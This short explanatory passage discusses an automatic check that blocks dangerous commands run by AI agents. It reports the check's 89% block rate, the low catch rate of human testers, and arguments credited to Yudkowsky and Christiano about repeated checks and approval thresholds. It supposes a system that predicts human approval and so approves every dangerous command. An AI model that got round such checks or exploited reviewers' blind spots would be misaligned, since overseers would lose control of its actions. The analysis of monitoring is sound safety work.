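Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation wears people out, but points out that 11% still got through. Human review would have added little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

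That overlap matters for another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a human makes ten checks, probably misses the problem on any one of them, but usually catches it at least once. If each check independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, ten checks would catch 77% of them. A system that predicted the most likely result of each check would still predict ten approvals. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because he expected a human who missed the problem on one check to miss it on the others too.

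A system trained on the testers' answers would correctly predict that most people approve the dangerous commands. If it acted on the most likely answer, it would approve all of them, despite the testers' objections. Christiano's 1% threshold would take those objections into account, but it could also flag a large share of harmless requests, because users already refuse 3% of ordinary permission requests.
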